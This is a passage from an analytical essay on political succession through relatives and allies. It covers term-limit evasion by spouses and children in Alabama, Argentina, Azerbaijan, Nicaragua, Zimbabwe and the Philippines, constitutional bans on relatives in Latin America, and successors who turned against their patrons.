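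Choosing any successor disappoints the patron's colleagues who wanted the office, and choosing a relative also suggests to them that it may never leave the family. Versteeg and colleagues add that voters often dislike family succession, but their evidence is thin. They cite Hillary Clinton, who ran many years after her husband left office, and Sandra Torres, whom a Guatemalan court kept off the ballot before voters could judge her. Voters easily elected both Lurleen Wallace and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner.

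A relative in office may be a proxy, an equal partner, or a ruler in their own right whose patron is dying or already dead. The best way to tell is to find a decision on which patron and relative disagreed and see who prevailed. If no such disagreement is known, it helps to know who chose the ministers, whom officials asked for instructions, and what changed when the patron fell ill or died. The relative's own projects are weaker evidence of independence, because the patron may not have cared about them.

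Public statements also don't establish whether a successor is independent of the relative they replaced. When Raúl Castro formally succeeded his brother Fidel as president of Cuba in 2008, he asked the National Assembly to let him consult Fidel on the most important decisions. A year later he dismissed two prominent officials whom Fidel had promoted. Fidel endorsed the dismissals in print, which makes them weaker evidence that Raúl was acting independently.

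### George and Lurleen Wallace in Alabama

Alabama's constitution barred a governor from serving two terms in a row. George Wallace, the segregationist elected in 1962, tried to have the limit changed but lost a long fight in the legislature. Time's *The Lurleen Gambit* reported that he thought he needed the governorship as a base for a third-party presidential campaign in 1968. In 1966 he put forward his wife Lurleen for governor. She was a former dime-store clerk who had never held office.

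The couple were open about the plan. Before the primary, Time reported that Lurleen had assured supporters she had no intention of really governing, and that George had told them, "I will make the policy decisions during her term of office." The article also mentioned an earlier couple, the Fergusons of Texas. The wife became governor there after the legislature had impeached her husband. Lurleen won the Democratic primary with 54 percent of the vote, according to the National Governors Association's *Gov. Lurleen Burns Wallace*. Her nine opponents included two former governors.

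Lurleen Wallace took office as governor of Alabama in January 1967. Her husband, George, moved into an office across the hall, and his staff stayed on. Officially he was her special assistant, paid a dollar a year, but the National Governors Association credits him with most of the important executive decisions. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's entry on George calls him the "de facto governor" of those years, though its entry on Lurleen says her administration was not simply rule by proxy.

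Lurleen had projects of her own. Her first executive order required banks holding state money to pay at least 2 percent interest on deposits kept for more than 30 days. After a visit to two state mental institutions left her visibly shaken, she asked for more staff, more beds and renovation. The legislature and the voters approved a $43 million bond issue for these improvements and for parks. There is no sign that George opposed any of this, so these projects show only that he let her pursue some goals of her own. She continued his policies on segregation, the issue that had made him famous.

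George also seems to have wanted the office more for its resources than for the power to make decisions. He preferred campaigning to governing and had often left the details to appointees. Five months into Lurleen's term, her cancer returned, and she spent long periods in Texas for treatment. A caretaker government ran the state while George campaigned for president, so neither of them governed Alabama closely for much of the term.

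When Lurleen died on 7 May 1968, George lost his access to the governor's office. The lieutenant governor, Albert Brewer, took over. Brewer had long been considered a "Wallace man" and replaced only a few of Wallace's aides, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Albert P. Brewer (1968-71)*. But he did not seek George's advice, according to Alabama NewsCenter (2017). George had to win the office back himself, and in 1970 he beat Brewer in the Democratic runoff by 34,000 votes. By his next election, in 1974, he no longer needed a stand-in because Alabama had amended its constitution to let governors succeed themselves.

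### Néstor and Cristina Kirchner in Argentina

Néstor Kirchner had not reached a term limit when he handed the Argentine presidency to his wife, Cristina. He had served one term, could legally run again in October 2007, and polled better than she did, as Time noted that year. The Mail & Guardian (2007) wrote that he would probably have won. Instead, his government announced in July that Cristina, a senator and experienced politician, would be the candidate. The Americas Program's *Cosmetic Changes* criticizes the party for holding no vote or debate on the choice.

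Project Syndicate's *Argentina's Two-for-One Presidency* reports that, according to his inner circle, Kirchner wanted to avoid becoming a lame duck in a second term. Argentina limits only consecutive terms, so if he and his wife alternated single terms, neither would ever reach the limit, and officials would always have to consider that the one out of office might return. The NZ Herald calculated that the couple could rule for 16 years this way, but the constitution would have let them continue even longer, since its rule against swapping posts applies to a president and vice-president, not to spouses.

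In a related explanation, Carlos Malamud, an analyst interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, said Kirchner believed that re-elected Argentine presidents always fared badly, so he preferred to have his own candidate win, with himself in the "second spot." Neither account proves that he planned to return in 2011, though both rest on the assumption that he expected to keep a large share of power.

Cristina won by 45 percent to 23. She also inherited the law-making powers that Congress had delegated to her husband, Néstor, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Argentina Ushers in Matrimonial Presidency*. Many Argentines believed that he still directed economic policy and dealt with the provincial governors. In 2008 he became the formal leader of the Peronist party.

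The first crisis reveals little about which of them was in charge, because husband and wife were on the same side throughout. In March 2008 the government raised taxes on farm exports, which set off four months of protests (Svampa, *The End of Kirchnerism*). The Senate rejected the increase that July, when Cristina's vice-president cast the tie-breaking vote against it.

Néstor died in October 2010, which ended any chance of the couple alternating in office. Cristina won again in 2011 with 54 percent and governed until she reached the term limit in 2015. She was clearly not a proxy after his death, but whether she had been one from 2007 is harder to judge. The government kept much the same course after he died, which is easier to explain if the couple had been governing together than if she had been waiting for his instructions. But she might also have kept to his policies after following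 his instructions for three years.

### Santiago del Estero

Gerardo Zamora and his wife, Claudia Ledesma Abdala, completed the exchange that the Kirchners could not, in the poor northern province of Santiago del Estero. Zamora became governor in 2005 and won a second term. The provincial constitution allowed only two terms in a row, but he tried to run for a third in 2013, arguing that his first did not count. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled against him less than a month before the rescheduled election. Ledesma Abdala ran in his place and won easily.

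She served one term while Zamora sat in the national Senate. He returned as governor in 2017 and won again in 2021. When he reached the limit a second time, in 2025, his chief of cabinet, Elías Suárez, became governor, and Zamora went back to the Senate.

Ledesma Abdala left office as soon as her husband, Zamora, could legally return, as one would expect of a placeholder. That timing doesn't show who ran the province during her term. The Supreme Court enforced the term limit against Zamora but had no ground to exclude his wife, so the governorship stayed in the family.

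A married couple had governed the province before. Carlos Juárez dominated it for much of the second half of the twentieth century, and his wife, Mercedes Aragonés, became governor in 2002. Many people in the province considered her powerful in her own right. Néstor Kirchner's national government removed her in 2004 after a scandal over two murders.

### Heydar and Ilham Aliyev in Azerbaijan

Heydar Aliyev died within weeks of the handover, so his son Ilham inherited the presidency rather than holding it for him. Heydar had prepared for the succession by having the constitution amended in 2002 to make the prime minister next in line if the president died, and by making Ilham prime minister in August 2003. This meant the family could keep the presidency whether Heydar died before the October election or lived to see Ilham win it.

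A term limit probably did not drive the handover from Heydar Aliyev to his son Ilham in Azerbaijan. Heydar had won presidential elections in 1993 and 1998, but the authorities still registered both him and Ilham as candidates for 2003. Heydar withdrew about two weeks before the vote, while he was being treated abroad. Ilham won an election that Versteeg and colleagues call fraudulent.

Versteeg and colleagues report that Ilham was effectively running the country before he became president. Once his father, Heydar, died, the old guard had no patron left to appeal to. In 2005 the authorities arrested two powerful ministers from Heydar's time, Farhad Aliyev (not a member of the ruling family) and Ali Insanov, and accused them of plotting a coup. Ilham did not need anyone's permission for the arrests, as a proxy would have.

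Ilham abolished the presidential term limit in 2009, so he has not needed a proxy. Like his father, he has put a relative next in line in case he dies, making his wife, Mehriban Aliyeva, first vice-president in 2017. George Wallace was not next in line when Lurleen died, so the governorship passed out of the family.

### Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo in Nicaragua

Ortega also removed his term limits before he promoted his wife. He led Nicaragua after the 1979 revolution, lost the 1990 election and returned to the presidency in January 2007. The constitution then barred consecutive terms and allowed only two in total, so both rules barred him from running in 2011. The Supreme Court set the limits aside in 2009, and the National Assembly abolished them in 2014.

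Murillo had been running much of the government for years before she became vice-president in January 2017. She coordinated its communications from 2007, spoke to the country on the radio almost daily, and supervised ministries and Sandinista mayors. Ortega was closer to the army, many of whose senior officers had served with him since the 1980s. Roughly, Murillo ran the administration and the party, while Ortega controlled the armed forces and made the final decisions.

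The division was probably never strict. Ligia Gómez, a former party official at the central bank, said that when mass protests began in April 2018, Murillo ordered party members to use every means against the protests. If Gómez is right, Murillo was giving orders on repression in her second year as vice-president. Gómez's account describes one episode and doesn't show whether Ortega had approved the order.

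A constitutional reform in early 2025 made Ortega and Murillo co-presidents. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and gave the presidency authority to coordinate parliament and the courts. If one co-president dies, the other stays in office. Murillo, as vice-president, would have finished Ortega's term anyway, so the reform matters more for giving her the presidency's powers while he is alive. Officers and ministers get used to obeying her, and there is no handover at which they might reconsider. Ortega shares the presidency itself, unlike the elder Berdimuhamedow, who took a separate post above his son's government.

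In July 2026 Ortega said that Nicaragua would hold no more elections, to keep the opposition from taking power (Hernández Orozco, 2026, *Daniel Ortega, el exguerrillero que liquida las elecciones en Nicaragua*). He then dropped out of public view for two months. El Espectador's *Murillo ya prepara la sucesión de Ortega en Nicaragua* (2026) reports that he reappeared in November amid doubts about his health, while Murillo was preparing the succession. He turned 81 that week, after almost twenty unbroken years in power (Iglesias, 2026, *Entre rumores sobre su salud, Ortega se acerca a dos décadas*).

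The government kept working during Ortega's two-month absence from public, which fits the view that Murillo runs it day to day. But he may still have been giving instructions in private. His absence also does not show whether Sandinista veterans and army officers are loyal to Murillo herself or obey her only because Ortega is alive to back her. The authorities have detained several veterans, including, in 2025, Bayardo Arce, a leader of the revolution and long-time adviser to Ortega. Many observers think Murillo is removing people who might resist her after Ortega dies, which would mean she expects his death to weaken her.

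### Robert and Grace Mugabe in Zimbabwe

Mugabe lost power in 2017 in a dispute over his succession, though no term limit was forcing him out. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms but did not count his earlier decades in office, so he could have run in 2018. His party, ZANU-PF, had already endorsed him. But he was 93, and the party had split between supporters of his wife, Grace, and supporters of the vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa.

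On 6 November 2017 Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, which appeared to clear the way for Grace. Within ten days the army had taken control of the capital. ZANU-PF then made Mnangagwa its leader in Mugabe's place and expelled Grace. Mugabe resigned on 21 November as parliament began to impeach him.

Grace had a following in the party's women's and youth wings, but Mnangagwa had ties to the generals and to veterans of the independence war. The generals and veterans had reason to fear that she would remove them next. When Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, they saw that they had lost the succession and had little time left to act. Because Mugabe was old, officials could not count on his protection for long, and those who stayed loyal to him might have to live with Grace as president for decades. The party and the army brought about Mugabe's fall, which ordinary Zimbabweans celebrated in the streets.

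Versteeg and colleagues count Mugabe's case as a failed attempt to evade a term limit through a faithful agent. But Mugabe could have run again, so the case is better evidence about the danger of promoting a relative than about term limits. The same doubt applies to Azerbaijan, so only three of the five cases the paper describes clearly involve a term limit.

### What term limits did to families in the Philippines

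Querubin looked beyond individual couples to test how often term limits dislodge political families in the Philippines, where more than half of congressmen and provincial governors have had a relative in elected office before them. The 1987 constitution limited both to three consecutive three-year terms. After reaching the limit, they can run for a different office immediately or for the same office after sitting out a term. The constitution also bans political dynasties, but the ban had no effect because Congress never defined "political dynasty".

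Querubin collected the names and votes of 6,920 candidates in Philippine elections from 1946 to 2007. He counted two people as relatives if they came from the same province and shared a family name, including a mother's or husband's name. This method would be poor in most countries, but it works better in the Philippines because a Spanish governor assigned different surnames to different towns in 1849.

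Querubin compared politicians in their third term, who had reached the limit, with those in their second, who had also won repeatedly but could still run. A comparison with all politicians below the limit would be misleading, since anyone who has won three elections is probably unusually strong. He then estimated the limit's effect as the change in the gap between the two groups since 1946–1972, when there were no limits.

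| Who still held office in the next term | Congressmen | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, in the same office | −56 | −64 |
| The same person, in Congress, the Senate or a governorship | −47 | −23 |
| The person or a relative, in the same office | −25 | −36 |
| The person or a relative, in any of these offices | −15 | −5 |

*Estimated effect of the term limit, in percentage points, from Querubin.*

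The limit clearly removed individuals from their seats, but most of the effect disappears when the count includes relatives and other offices. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Querubin finds no evidence that term limits reduced families' hold on power.

This is a little too strong for congressmen. The standard error on the 15-point drop is about 9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 33 points. The estimate for governors is close to zero but even less precise. Querubin also compared politicians limited after nine years with earlier ones who had served eight, since terms used to be four years long. In that check, the families of congressmen lost 34 points, a clearly significant effect. He treats this result with caution because the check has to include first-term politicians, who may differ in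 other ways.

Two features of the study, by contrast, make term limits look more effective than they were. The data omit mayors, though many congressmen from cities run for mayor when they reach the limit. Limits also seem to have let weaker politicians reach a third term, because strong challengers waited for an open seat. The share of new congressmen who went on to a third term doubled from 24 to 48 percent.

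Of the 218 congressmen who reached the term limit between the 1995 and 2004 elections, 87, or 40 percent, had a relative take their seat at the next election. (Querubin's table gives 31 percent because its total includes the 2007 group, whose replacements were not yet known.) About half either had a relative take their seat or became governor or senator themselves, while the rest lost their hold on these offices for at least a term.

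Many of them later returned to office. Querubin finds that, over the longer run, term limits reduced a congressman's own chance of ever holding one of these offices again by 32 percentage points but left the family's chance almost unchanged. This is a generous measure of survival, because it counts a family as having kept its power even if it spent nine years out of office before returning. The result still suggests that the limits were more reliable at ending individual careers than at removing families from power.

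Some relatives were plainly placeholders, whom Filipinos call benchwarmers. Antonio Cuenco represented a district of Cebu City until he reached the term limit in 1998. His wife Nancy held the seat for one term, then left politics, and he returned for another nine years. More often, the relative stayed in politics and the family gained offices. In Camiguin province, the term limit led Pedro Romualdo to move from Congress to the governorship in 1998, and his son Jurdin took his seat, giving the family two major offices instead of one. When both reached their limits in 2007, they exchanged offices.

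Term limits also changed which relatives entered politics. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) found that the limits led to a large increase in women running for mayor and winning, and that female relatives of the departing mayors accounted for the whole increase. A Cato Institute brief on the study, *Political Dynasties, Term Limits, and Female Political Empowerment*, suggests that a mayor forced out fairly young may turn to his wife because he has no son old enough to run.

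Some of these women may have been placeholders, as Nancy Cuenco's short career suggests she was, and others may have made their own decisions from the first day. Election records show that a family kept an office, but not whether a mayor took instructions from her husband.

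## Laws that bar relatives and close allies from succeeding

Some constitutions bar a leader's close relatives from running in the next election, whether or not anyone suspects that the leader would control them. It is much easier to prove that a president is married to her predecessor than that she takes instructions from him. Several of these constitutions also bar ministers and vice-presidents who have recently been in office.

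### How the law counts relatives

Most of these bans measure kinship in degrees. The degree between two blood relatives is the number of steps up the family tree from one of them to their nearest common ancestor and back down to the other. A president's first cousin is a relative in the fourth degree, because the steps go up to the president's parent and grandparent, then down to an aunt or uncle and the cousin. Parents and children are in the first degree, siblings and grandparents in the second, and nephews and aunts in the third.

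A relative by marriage is related to the president in the same degree as to the president's spouse. For example, a president's husband is two steps from his brother, one up to their parent and one down to the brother, so the brother is the president's second-degree relative by marriage.

This method does not work for spouses, because there are no steps to count between them. Guatemala's civil code treats spouses as relatives but assigns them no degree. Lawyers can therefore dispute whether a ban that lists only degrees covers the spouse, who may well be the patron's first choice.

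### Four constitutions compared

Guatemala's Article 186, in Constitute Project's *Guatemala 1985 (rev. 1993)*, bars relatives of the sitting president to the fourth degree by blood and the second by marriage. Honduras's Article 240, in the text published by the Organization of American States, uses the same degrees but also names the spouse. Costa Rica's Article 132, in Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones' *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica*, lists relationships instead of degrees. Brazil's ban is in Article 14, paragraph 7, of its 1988 constitution.

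| | Relatives who may not run for president | Whose relatives | Ministers | Vice-presidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Fourth degree by blood, second by marriage | The sitting president; leaders of a coup | Must have left six months before | May not run if they served in the current term |
| Honduras | Spouse; fourth degree by blood, second by marriage | Anyone who exercised the presidency in the year before the election | Must have left six months before | Must have left six months before |
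| Costa Rica | Ancestors, descendants and siblings, by blood or marriage | Anyone who held the presidency on election day or in the six months before | Must have left twelve months before | Must have left twelve months before |
| Brazil | Spouse; second degree by blood, marriage or adoption | The president, and anyone who stood in during the last six months | A separate law requires them to leave six months before | May run |

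These bans on presidents' relatives are temporary. Xiomara Castro's husband, Manuel Zelaya, lost the Honduran presidency in a 2009 coup, so she could legally run in 2013 and again in 2021, when she won.

Read literally, Costa Rica's clause lets a president's wife run for president, because she is not his ancestor, descendant or sibling, but it bars her brother. A court might well read the clause more broadly. For seats in the legislature, Article 109 uses the broader wording "relatives" to the second degree, according to Área Comisiones Legislativas II's *Establecimiento de causales de inelegibilidad para optar a la Presidencia* (2025).

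Brazil's ban covers fewer relatives than Guatemala's but more offices. A mayor's wife can't run for any elected post in her husband's town, and a governor's son can't run for any in the state. The president's relatives face the same ban nationwide. Relatives who already hold an elected post may seek re-election to it.

Brazilian courts also let a relative run for the leader's post if the leader was eligible for re-election and resigned at least six months before the vote. Anthony Garotinho resigned as governor of Rio de Janeiro in April 2002, during his first term, and his wife Rosinha won the governorship that October. The courts count a couple's terms together, so the Garotinhos could hold only two in a row between them, the same limit that applies to a single governor. This rule would have prevented the Kirchners from alternating indefinitely in Argentina's presidency.

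### Sandra Torres's divorce

Torres already had a great deal of power while her husband, Álvaro Colom, was president of Guatemala. Article 197 barred the president's relatives from the cabinet, but she coordinated the government's main anti-poverty programmes through a presidential council. In March 2011 she announced that she would run to succeed him in that September's election. Versteeg and colleagues note that she announced their divorce at the same time, although the couple had not fallen out.

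The divorce went through in April. Torres could now argue that Article 186 bars only relatives, and that she no longer was one.

The electoral tribunal rejected her candidacy anyway, probably on 30 June. The Tico Times' *Guatemala court rejects former first lady’s presidential bid* attributes a ruling of that date to the Supreme Court, but Versteeg and colleagues say the tribunal ruled first and cite a 1 July newspaper report of its decision. An appellate court then ordered the election authorities to let her run, but the Supreme Court reversed that order. On 8 August, about five weeks before the vote, the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld her exclusion, which left the ruling party without a presidential candidate.

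The divorce did not make Torres eligible because Guatemalan law has a general rule against evasion. If someone uses one legal provision to reach a result that another forbids, judges apply the one the person was trying to avoid. The courts could therefore accept the divorce as valid and still treat Torres as the president's wife for the purposes of Article 186.

This rule required the judges to decide why the couple had divorced, which was easy because Torres had announced the divorce and her candidacy together. The motive would have been much harder to prove for a couple who separated quietly two years before the election. The ban no longer applied to Torres once Colom had left office, and she ran in 2015, 2019 and 2023, losing the run-off each time.

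The Guatemalan case contradicts one of the main findings in Versteeg and colleagues' survey, that Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only court that has ever halted an attempt to evade a term limit. They also count Colom's plan as such an attempt and report that Guatemala's courts stopped it. The ban on relatives let the judges decide the case on Torres's marriage to Colom, without ruling on whether she would obey him as president, which no court could have established.

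### Brazil's rule on divorce

In October 2009, Brazil's Supreme Court addressed sham divorces by adopting a binding precedent, a short rule that every lower court and public authority must follow. Ending a marriage during the leader's term does not lift the ban on the spouse, so judges don't need to ask why the couple separated. If Guatemala had had this rule, Torres would have known in March 2011 that a divorce would not make her eligible.

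The rule also affects people whose divorces are real. A mayor's former wife who opposes him still can't run against his chosen successor if they divorced during his term. The Supreme Court limited the rule in 2014, when it held that the precedent does not apply if the marriage ends because the leader has died. That is sensible, since he can no longer exercise power through his widow.

Unmarried couples are another problem for a ban based on legal status. In 2004 Brazil's top electoral court refused to let a mayor's same-sex partner succeed her in the state of Pará, although Brazil did not yet recognise same-sex unions. The court reasoned that the relationship created the same political interest as a marriage.

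### Mexico and Kazakhstan

A constitutional amendment that Mexico published on 1 April 2025 bars people from directly succeeding a relative as president, governor, mayor or member of Congress. The ban explicitly covers spouses and unmarried partners, including those who divorced or separated from the officeholder in the three years before the election. It also covers ancestors and descendants of any degree, other blood relatives to the fourth degree, and relatives by marriage to the second. The amendment also ends immediate re-election for legislators and mayors.

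President Claudia Sheinbaum wanted the ban on relatives to apply from the 2027 elections, but the Senate postponed it to 2030. The delay helped several families in the governing coalition. In San Luis Potosí, for example, the governor's wife was a senator and a likely candidate to succeed him in 2027. Sheinbaum's party, Morena, said it would apply the rule to its own candidates from 2027 anyway.

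The Mexican ban covers only relatives of the current officeholder. Andrés Manuel López Obrador left the presidency in 2024, so the ban would not stop his son from running for president in 2030. The ban also lets relatives seek a different office, so families could still keep power by moving between posts, as Querubin found they often did in the Philippines.

After Tokayev's break with Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan restricted appointments instead. In June 2022, voters approved a constitutional amendment that barred the president's close relatives from political posts in the civil service and from running state-owned companies. Relatives could still run for president, but a ban on appointments can matter a great deal for succession. In Azerbaijan, such a rule, if enforced, would have stopped Heydar Aliyev from making his son Ilham prime minister and Ilham from making his wife first vice-president.

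### The Philippine ban that Congress never defined

The Philippine constitution of 1987 requires the state to "prohibit political dynasties as may be defined by law." Congress has never passed a general law to define them, so nobody can enforce the clause against a governor or senator. The one exception, since 2016, is for village youth councils, whose candidates may not be close relatives of officials elected in the same area.

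Congress has a reason not to ban political dynasties, since most of its members belong to one. The figure is more than 80 percent in the House and 83 percent in the Senate, according to *HB 8389 is a fake anti-dynasty bill* (2026), a statement by the left-wing party Partido Lakas ng Masa. The House nevertheless passed an anti-dynasty bill on 3 June 2026 by 267 votes to 20, with 7 abstentions. The party also cites a Pulse Asia survey from earlier that year in which public support for a ban ranged from 53 percent in Mindanao to 81 percent in the Visayas.

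It is suspicious that a chamber full of dynasties voted so heavily for a bill against them. The House majority leader, Sandro Marcos, who is the president's son, conceded that the bill was not the strongest version but said it was the one that could get enough votes (Orcullo, 2026, *Sandro*). Another congressman, Paolo Ortega, called it the most realistic version (Magbanua, 2026, *Rep. Ortega calls House anti-dynasty bill ‘most realistic’ version*). Business and civic groups opposed it and warned that it could strengthen the dynasties (Virata, 2026, *Business groups reject anti-dynasty bill*). Another complaint is that it does nothing about the conditions in which dynasties flourish (Beltran, 2026, *Will Philippines’ new bill entrench the political dynasties it aims to curb?*).

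The bill still had to pass the Senate, and in early November 2026 campaigners were still pressing for a law. Desiderio (2026) reports in *Business groups back people's initiative vs dynasties* that business groups were now supporting a people's initiative, which lets voters propose a law if 10 percent of them sign a petition, including at least 3 percent in every congressional district. The groups also cited a Supreme Court ruling that directed Congress to pass an anti-dynasty law urgently. But a court can't easily force legislators to vote for a bill, and it has even less control over how strong the bill is.

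To stop placeholders, a Philippine law has to ban relatives from succeeding one another. A ban on relatives holding office at the same time would have stopped the Romualdos of Camiguin, where the father was governor while the son sat in Congress. But it would not have affected Nancy Cuenco, who held her husband's seat for one term and then gave it back, unless he had taken another post in the meantime.

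### What a patron does when relatives can't run

Allies are harder to bar than relatives because a legislature can't list everyone who might be loyal to the president. Putin, Calles, Nazarbayev and Milošević chose successors from outside their families, so a ban on relatives would not have affected them. Of the five cases that Versteeg and colleagues describe, only those in Azerbaijan, Zimbabwe and Guatemala involved a relative.

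Bans on ministers running for president cover some of these allies, but they mostly force the patron to choose earlier. Medvedev was a first deputy prime minister when Putin endorsed him in December 2007, less than three months before the election. Under a six-month rule like Guatemala's, he would have had to leave the government by the start of September. Officials might then have guessed Putin's choice sooner, and Putin would have spent longer as a potential lame duck.

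Some laws require officials to resign by a deadline before they can run, and a patron can also use such a rule against candidates he doesn't want. Calles did this in 1928 by keeping Mexico's leading politicians in their posts past the deadline.

Costa Rica has one of the stricter rules, but an outgoing president's minister still succeeded him. President Rodrigo Chaves could not run again in February 2026. Laura Fernández, one of his senior ministers, resigned at the end of January 2025, just over twelve months before the vote, and won. She then appointed Chaves to her cabinet. La Nación's *Presidencialismo dual* describes Fernández as having the constitutional authority while Chaves keeps political influence and runs two strategic ministries.

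In a University of Costa Rica survey on Fernández's first 100 days, 84 percent of respondents thought Chaves influenced the government's decisions, according to Q Costa Rica's *84% of Costa Ricans perceive that Rodrigo Chaves influences the government* (2026). Fernández denies that he does. According to El Financiero's *Cuatro meses después, ¿qué papel ha asumido el ‘presidente’ Chaves* (2026), Chaves calls her his boss, but on 2 September she called him "president" in public and explained that she still addresses him that way.

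None of this proves that Fernández is a proxy. Any finance minister influences the government, and Chaves had another reason to want a cabinet post, because he faced criminal cases and ministers have immunity from prosecution. Fernández can also dismiss him at any time. She is not an obvious placeholder either, because Costa Rica makes former presidents wait eight years and Chaves can't return before 2034. But she could still have run legally if she had privately promised Chaves to follow his instructions. Costa Rica's constitution treats acts that violate the free succession of presidents as treason, but a prosecutor would need evidence of such a promise.

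A ban on relatives may still make ruling through a successor less reliable. If relatives are less likely than allies to turn on a leader, the ban removes his safest choice. A ban on recent ministers could make it more reliable, because it favours people like Ortiz Rubio in Mexico, who had been away from government and had no following of his own.

### Zury Ríos and the right to run

The main objection to these bans is that they take away a person's right to run because of who their relatives are. In Guatemala, for example, Zury Ríos was fourteen when her father, General Efraín Ríos Montt, took power in a coup in 1982. She was among the leading candidates for president in May 2019 when the Constitutional Court excluded her under Article 186, which bars close relatives of coup leaders, according to MercoPress.

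A ban on relatives is usually meant to stop a leader from ruling through the family, but that purpose can't justify excluding Ríos in 2019, because her father had lost power in 1983 and died in 2018. Guatemala could argue instead that its ban deters coups by denying the plotters' families any later benefit. But few officers planning a coup are likely to consider whether their children could run for president, and deterrence is a weak reason to bar someone for life over something she did not do.

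Guatemala has also applied the clause inconsistently. In 2003 the Constitutional Court let Ríos Montt himself run, although the same article bars coup leaders. His daughter ran in 2015 and 2023. The family relationship was never in doubt, so the different outcomes came from how judges read the clause, including whether it applied to a coup before the 1985 constitution. A ban on relatives is easier to check than a ban on puppets, but its effect still depends on how courts interpret it.

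Opponents of bans on relatives can also appeal to the American Convention on Human Rights, which allows states to regulate the right to run for office only on listed grounds, such as age, nationality, residence or a criminal conviction. The list includes neither family ties nor previous service as president, yet in 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that states may ban indefinite presidential re-election. Supporters can argue that if a state may bar the president, it may also bar close relatives for a short time to keep the president from evading the limit.

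I find this reply much stronger for the bans in Honduras and Brazil than for Guatemala's rule on coups.

Honduras's ban lapses a year after the president leaves office, whereas Guatemala's rule on coups has no end date. Even a short ban on spouses falls mainly on women, because most presidents and governors are men. In the Philippines, a strict ban on succession would have kept out many of the female relatives who became mayors because of term limits.

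### Whether the bans reduce family succession

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of how much these bans reduce succession by relatives. Comparing countries would not settle the question, because countries with powerful political families have more reason to adopt a ban, and those families have more influence over its wording. Presidential elections are also too rare to provide many cases. Torres's exclusion shows that a ban can stop a particular candidate, but not how many other relatives never tried to run.

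Brazil would be a good place to study how political families respond to a ban, since its ban applies in more than 5,500 municipalities. It covers relatives up to the second degree, so a mayor's brother can't run but a nephew, who is in the third degree, can. If Brazilian families get around the ban by choosing more distant relatives, nephews and cousins should succeed mayors more often there than in comparable places without a ban. If they turn to allies instead, family succession would fall, but departing mayors might keep just as much power.

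## Successors who turned against the leaders who chose them

A patron whose relatives can't run has to rely on an ally, and some allies have jailed the leaders who chose them. Almazbek Atambayev of Kyrgyzstan, Rafael Correa of Ecuador and Bakili Muluzi of Malawi each reached a term limit, backed a successor and fell out with him within a year. Their cases show how a new president can win such a fight, but they are little evidence of how often successors turn against their patrons.

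### The fate of former leaders

The broadest evidence comes from *Ungrateful Successors* (Karibayeva 2025), a dissertation covering 1,272 authoritarian successions between 1946 and 2025. That total presumably includes coups and deaths in office as well as managed successions.

Karibayeva argues that a successor dislikes sharing authority with a politically active predecessor but tolerates it in normal times. The successor turns on the predecessor only in a legitimacy crisis, when people start to doubt the successor's right to rule. He may then just push the old leader out of politics, or he may resort to purges and prison, depending on how strong an organisation each of them has at that moment.

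Tokayev's removal of Nazarbayev during the unrest of January 2022 fits Karibayeva's argument very well, but Kazakhstan is one of the countries Karibayeva studied in depth, so it isn't an independent test. Nearly every new president faces some crisis in the first year or two, and it is easy to decide afterwards which one mattered. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a former president may return to politics because he sees his successor moving against him. The full text of the study is under embargo, and the abstract gives no figure for how often chosen successors turn on their patrons.

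Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8 percent of leaders who left office through regular procedures suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those who lost office irregularly, usually in a coup. A president who steps down at a term limit belongs to the safer group. But that group also includes many democratic leaders who simply retired, and the data generally cover only the first year after a leader's exit, so they generally miss later punishment. The order for Correa's arrest came about 13 months after he left office, Atambayev's first arrest after about 20 months, and Muluzi's after about 26.

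Staying in office can be dangerous too. Presidents without term limits face a higher risk of a coup, assassination or other unconstitutional removal, according to the Research Council of Norway's summary of a 2014 book by the political scientist Alexander Baturo. *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, also by Baturo, argues that the prospect of another career makes leaders more willing to leave. This may bear on Karibayeva's finding, because a former president with nothing else to do is more likely to keep interfering.

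Rules that a leader writes before leaving office can offer some protection. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) found that in transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if their own constitution stayed in force. This protection is less reliable against a chosen successor, who often inherits the parliamentary majority needed to change the constitution, than against a democratic opposition, which may find it hard to change.

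### Atambayev and Jeenbekov in Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan's constitution allowed a president only one six-year term, so Atambayev, who took office in 2011, had to leave office for good in 2017. Two of his predecessors had fled abroad after uprisings. *The Failure of Atambayev's Planned Power Transition* (Umarov, 2019) describes his careful plan to avoid their fate. In 2016 he had the constitution changed to shift power from the president to the prime minister, and he put allies in important posts. He apparently meant to become prime minister himself after the 2020 parliamentary elections.

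Atambayev chose Sooronbay Jeenbekov as his candidate for president. Jeenbekov was a quiet party colleague whom Atambayev had known since the 1990s and had made agriculture minister and then prime minister. Jeenbekov's support rose from 4 to 40 percent in six months of campaigning with Atambayev's help, and he won with 54 percent. In his first order as president, Jeenbekov gave Atambayev the title of Hero of the Kyrgyz Republic.

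Atambayev held no government post, but he kept lecturing Jeenbekov in public. He boasted that he had beaten corruption, while Jeenbekov promised a new campaign against it and a purge of the security services. On 28 March 2018 they talked privately for four hours and never met in public again. Three days later Atambayev became chairman of the ruling Social Democratic Party, which he had founded. He soon declared it an opposition party, although it dominated parliament and nearly the whole political elite belonged to it.

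Jeenbekov avoided public argument and quickly replaced staff in the government, the presidential administration, the Security Council and the security services. A scandal made this much easier. The capital's heating plant had failed in January 2018, shortly after a modernisation funded by a $386 million Chinese loan, and investigators found inflated bills, including $600 for a pair of pliers. Parliament voted out the prime minister, Sapar Isakov, whom Atambayev had called his right-hand man, and prosecutors charged 30 officials.

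The heating failure is an awkward example of the legitimacy crisis in Karibayeva's theory, because it discredited Atambayev's people far more than it did Jeenbekov. Atambayev's own behaviour fits better. He used his television channel to accuse Jeenbekov of buying votes in 2017, and later said he did not recognise him as president. According to bne IntelliNews, he also publicly apologised for bringing Jeenbekov to power.

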